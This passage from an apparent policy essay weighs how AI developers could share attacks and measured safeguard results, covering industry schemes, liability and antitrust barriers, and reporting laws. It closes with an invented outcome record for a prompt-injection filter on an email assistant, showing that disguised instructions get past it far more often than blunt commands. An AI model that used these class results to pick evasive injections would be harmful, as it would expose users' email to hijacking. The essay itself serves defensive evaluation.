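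A SAFE member would send a confidential first report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its remedy within 90 days. The description of the remedy is the closest any of these schemes comes to an outcome record, but it would show whether the remedy worked only if the company also reported the attack success rate before and after. That should be feasible, because the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE could publish reusable tests, which members could run both times.

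SAFE would have a large gap if the leading developers stayed out. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. The proposal concerns security incidents, so a jailbreak that only produces harmful text would probably not qualify.

### A catalog of 831 proposals

Companies looking for safeguard designs already have long public lists to choose from. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. NIST's profile for generative AI supplied 203 of them, and a UK government paper supplied 170. Another ten came from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The researchers, most of them at MIT, sorted the measures into 23 groups, including board oversight, whistleblower protection, content filters and staged releases.

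For each measure, the database gives an identifier, a name and usually a description. It has no field for who has used the measure, on what system or with what result. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their measures to the risks they should reduce, but these links show only what each measure is for. The catalog does serve its purpose of giving people common terms. Saeri and colleagues found, for example, that documents used "red teaming" for quite different activities. But a measure's appearance in five documents shows only that it is popular with people who write frameworks, and doesn't show that it works.

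The main schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Attacks or incidents | Safeguard designs | Measured safeguard effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, among members | Some, among members | None published |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Yes, with limits on who receives them | No | No |
| SAFE (draft) | Yes | Planned | Not required, though members would describe their remedies |
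| MIT database | No | Names and short descriptions | No |

### What companies could gain

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes. Sharing is especially useful when a failure has an identifiable cause, because other developers can look for the same cause even if their models are very different. For example, Chen and colleagues found that the original SecAlign recipe for training against prompt injection had taught a model to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. Other developers can now vary the position of the injections in their own training data, without first knowing whether the recipe would fail on their models.

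Outcome records would also help companies decide what to test first. When Wang and colleagues compared 11 filter setups on two models, the setups ranked in almost the same order on both. A company that relied on this ranking and tested only the top three would save almost three quarters of the work. It would still need to test those three, because even a safeguard with a well-measured average effect can have a much smaller effect on the next model.

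Sharing could also preserve results that companies now have little reason to publish. Suppose 20 companies each test a safeguard that does nothing. Each runs 100 attacks with it and 100 without, and attacks succeed half the time. By chance, about one company in 40 would measure a statistically significant improvement, here a drop of at least 14 percentage points in the attack success rate. The chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is about 40%. If that company publishes its result and the others don't, everyone else will see one successful test of a useless safeguard. If all 20 shared their results, everyone could see that the average effect was close to zero.

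### Why companies don't contribute

McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the AI Incident Database was meant to be one part of a network to which companies and governments also contributed. After eight years this has not happened as hoped, and McGregor thinks companies have held back mainly because of legal liability. If someone sues over harm a product did, the company may have to give the other side's lawyers any written record it kept of that harm. Companies therefore have a strong reason not to record failures, even though their engineers understand those failures best.

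McGregor points to a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, with about 2,000 similar cases waiting. Many companies collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but other companies would learn nothing from it.

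The account draws on McGregor's long experience and many conversations, not on a survey, so it doesn't show how much liability matters compared with secrecy or lack of time. It also concerns records of harm. A record of a safeguard test should be less dangerous to a company, because the test has no victims. Still, if a company knows that a quarter of attacks get past its filter and one later harms someone, the record could be used as evidence that the company knew. The company could also use it to show that it had tested its product and chosen the best available safeguard.

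Companies face practical obstacles as well as legal ones. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, and that reporting it to one developer doesn't speed up reporting it to another. Organizations also ask for different information and use incompatible categories of harm. Records of safeguard results would be incompatible too if each company measured success differently.

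Attackers could use the records too. If a record shows that a filter stops blunt commands but misses disguised ones, an attacker knows to write disguised ones. Leaving out the wording of the attacks helps only partly, because the weakness is still visible in the results for each class. A scheme could show the class results only to members and let a neutral organization hold the attacks and run them on request, as the Arena's organizers do. This would lower the risk, but it would prevent outsiders from checking the results.

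Sharing results also raises concerns under competition law, because authorities may object when rivals exchange information or coordinate their plans. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes a September 2026 lawsuit that accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also covers the debate about companies that coordinate the release of new capabilities. A record of how a filter performed on a model already on sale is different, since it needn't include prices, customers or launch dates.

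Companies may still hesitate to share results if they can't tell where the legal limits are. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow. Companies also need to know when the government might have to publish information they provide voluntarily. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection. The Forum's agreement suggests that at least some sharing is possible under current law, although defining its scope and legal protections took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers.

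Even accurate records could do harm by making people too confident. A buyer who reads that a filter removed 87% of successful attacks may skip testing it on their own system. If many companies install the same filter because of its good record, an attacker who finds a way past it can use that method against all of them. Adding more filters won't fully solve this, since Luo and Han's results suggest that different filters often miss the same attacks.

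### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting won't supply the missing safeguard results, because it covers only severe incidents. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't require developers to report attack success rates before and after a corrective measure. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first enforcement requests in October 2026, to OpenAI and Anthropic, over security breaches by their agents.

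California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, but not an ordinary jailbreak, even one that defeats every safeguard on a product. McGregor adds that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyze and distribute such reports on a large scale.

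Federal reporting is at an earlier stage. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in mid-June 2026, would define terms such as "vulnerability", "hazard" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary measures. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the bill's terms and thresholds, and recommends that governments start with security incidents, where they have decades of experience and companies object less. The government is also working on reporting without new legislation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the US Super Intelligence Force, at its first meeting in October 2026, gave the official Emil Michael the job of setting up incident reporting mechanisms.

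Legal duties could even reduce voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will tell one another less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The Forum has an interest in this argument, since its members would have to do the reporting, but companies would have a real incentive to share less. A law could avoid the problem by basing the duty on the harm, so that a company would have to make the same report whether or not it had shared anything.

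### How far aviation and cybersecurity are a guide

Supporters of sharing often point to aviation. SAFE's designers modeled it on a confidential NASA system to which pilots and others report safety problems. That system has received more than a million reports, according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, holds the reports and removes the names, and people who report get some protection from punishment. SAFE would offer confidentiality but, as Axios notes, no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. NVIDIA's Julien Soriano says there has been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share, though they may be less willing when they have an embarrassing incident to report.

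A million reports show that people will use a reporting system they trust, but they don't show how many accidents it prevented. McGregor credits aviation's safety record to the systematic study of failures, and the Linux Foundation makes a similar case for shared learning, but neither gives a measured effect. Engines, navigation and training also improved over the decades as flying became safer, so the accident record alone can't show how much of the gain came from sharing. The evidence from health care is less encouraging, as CSET found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

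The comparison with aviation is also weaker for remedies. If a part fails on one aircraft, airlines can inspect the same part on every aircraft of that type, and a better part should help them all, but a safety instruction can help one language model and do nothing for another. Attackers also change their methods in response to a safeguard, whereas bad weather doesn't change in response to a safety report. Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because its attackers adapt too, and companies in that field routinely exchange information about attacks. But a software fix usually works for everyone who runs the same version. Aviation and cybersecurity therefore give companies a stronger reason to share attacks and near misses than to copy another company's safeguard without testing it.

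AI developers could directly measure the benefit of sharing attacks. After one of the Arena's planned quarterly contests, the organizers could give each developer a random half of the successful attacks on its model and hold back the rest for three months. They would then replay both halves on the developer's next model. If the shared half succeeded less often, sharing would have helped, at least against those attacks. The organizers would have to keep near-copies of an attack in the same half, or the developer would receive close versions of attacks they meant to hold back. The developer would have to wait three months to learn about some of its model's weaknesses, so the organizers should release the most dangerous attacks immediately.

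### A record that another company could use

A useful outcome record has to let a reader judge how similar the tested system is to the reader's own, and what the safeguard did against each class of attack. Here is an example for an invented filter in an invented email assistant:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Email assistant on model M, version 2, reasoning off; can read, search and send email; no other filters |
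| Safeguard | A filter that scores each incoming email from 0 to 1 for hidden instructions and withholds it from the model above 0.7 |
| Test | September 2026, by the company that built the filter; 300 prompt injections, each tried once with the filter and once without |
| Judge | A program checks whether the assistant sent the forbidden email; people checked 100 random results from each condition and disagreed with it on 5 of the 200 |
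| Overall result | 148 successes without the filter (49%) and 72 with it (24%); effect 25 points, plus or minus 7 |
| Adaptive attacks | Two people spent 20 hours on each condition; they broke 9 of 10 tasks without the filter and 8 of 10 with it |
| Cost | The filter withheld 23 of 1,000 ordinary emails |
| What did not work | A threshold of 0.5 withheld 110 of the 1,000 ordinary emails; a written warning alone had an effect of 2 points, plus or minus 8 |
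| Retests by others | Company B, model N, same attacks: 66 successes without the filter (22%) and 45 with it (15%) |
| Access | Members see the results; an independent tester holds the attacks and runs them on request |
| Test again when | The model, the filter, its threshold or the assistant's tools change |

The record also needs the results for each class of attack:

| Class of attack | Attacks | Successes without the filter | Successes with it |
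|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt commands | 120 | 48 | 6 |
| Forged messages from the user | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Instructions disguised as business text | 80 | 40 | 36 |

Suppose company C is considering this filter. Attacks succeed 40% of the time on its assistant, made up of 4 points from blunt commands, 4 from forged messages and 32 from disguised instructions. From the overall result, a relative reduction of 51%, company C would expect the filter to remove about 21 points. But in the test, 12.5% of successful blunt commands still worked with the filter, as did 50% of forged messages and 90% of disguised instructions. Applying these shares to its own failures gives a different estimate:

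remaining attack success rate = 4 × 0.125 + 4 × 0.5 + 32 × 0.9 = 31.3%

The filter would then remove only about 9 points. Company B's retest found a relative reduction of 32%, which also suggests that 21 points is too optimistic. The estimate is least certain for disguised instructions, the class that matters most to company C, because the measured effect of 5 points comes from 80 attacks and could be off by about 15 points either way. Company C should therefore begin its own test with disguised instructions.
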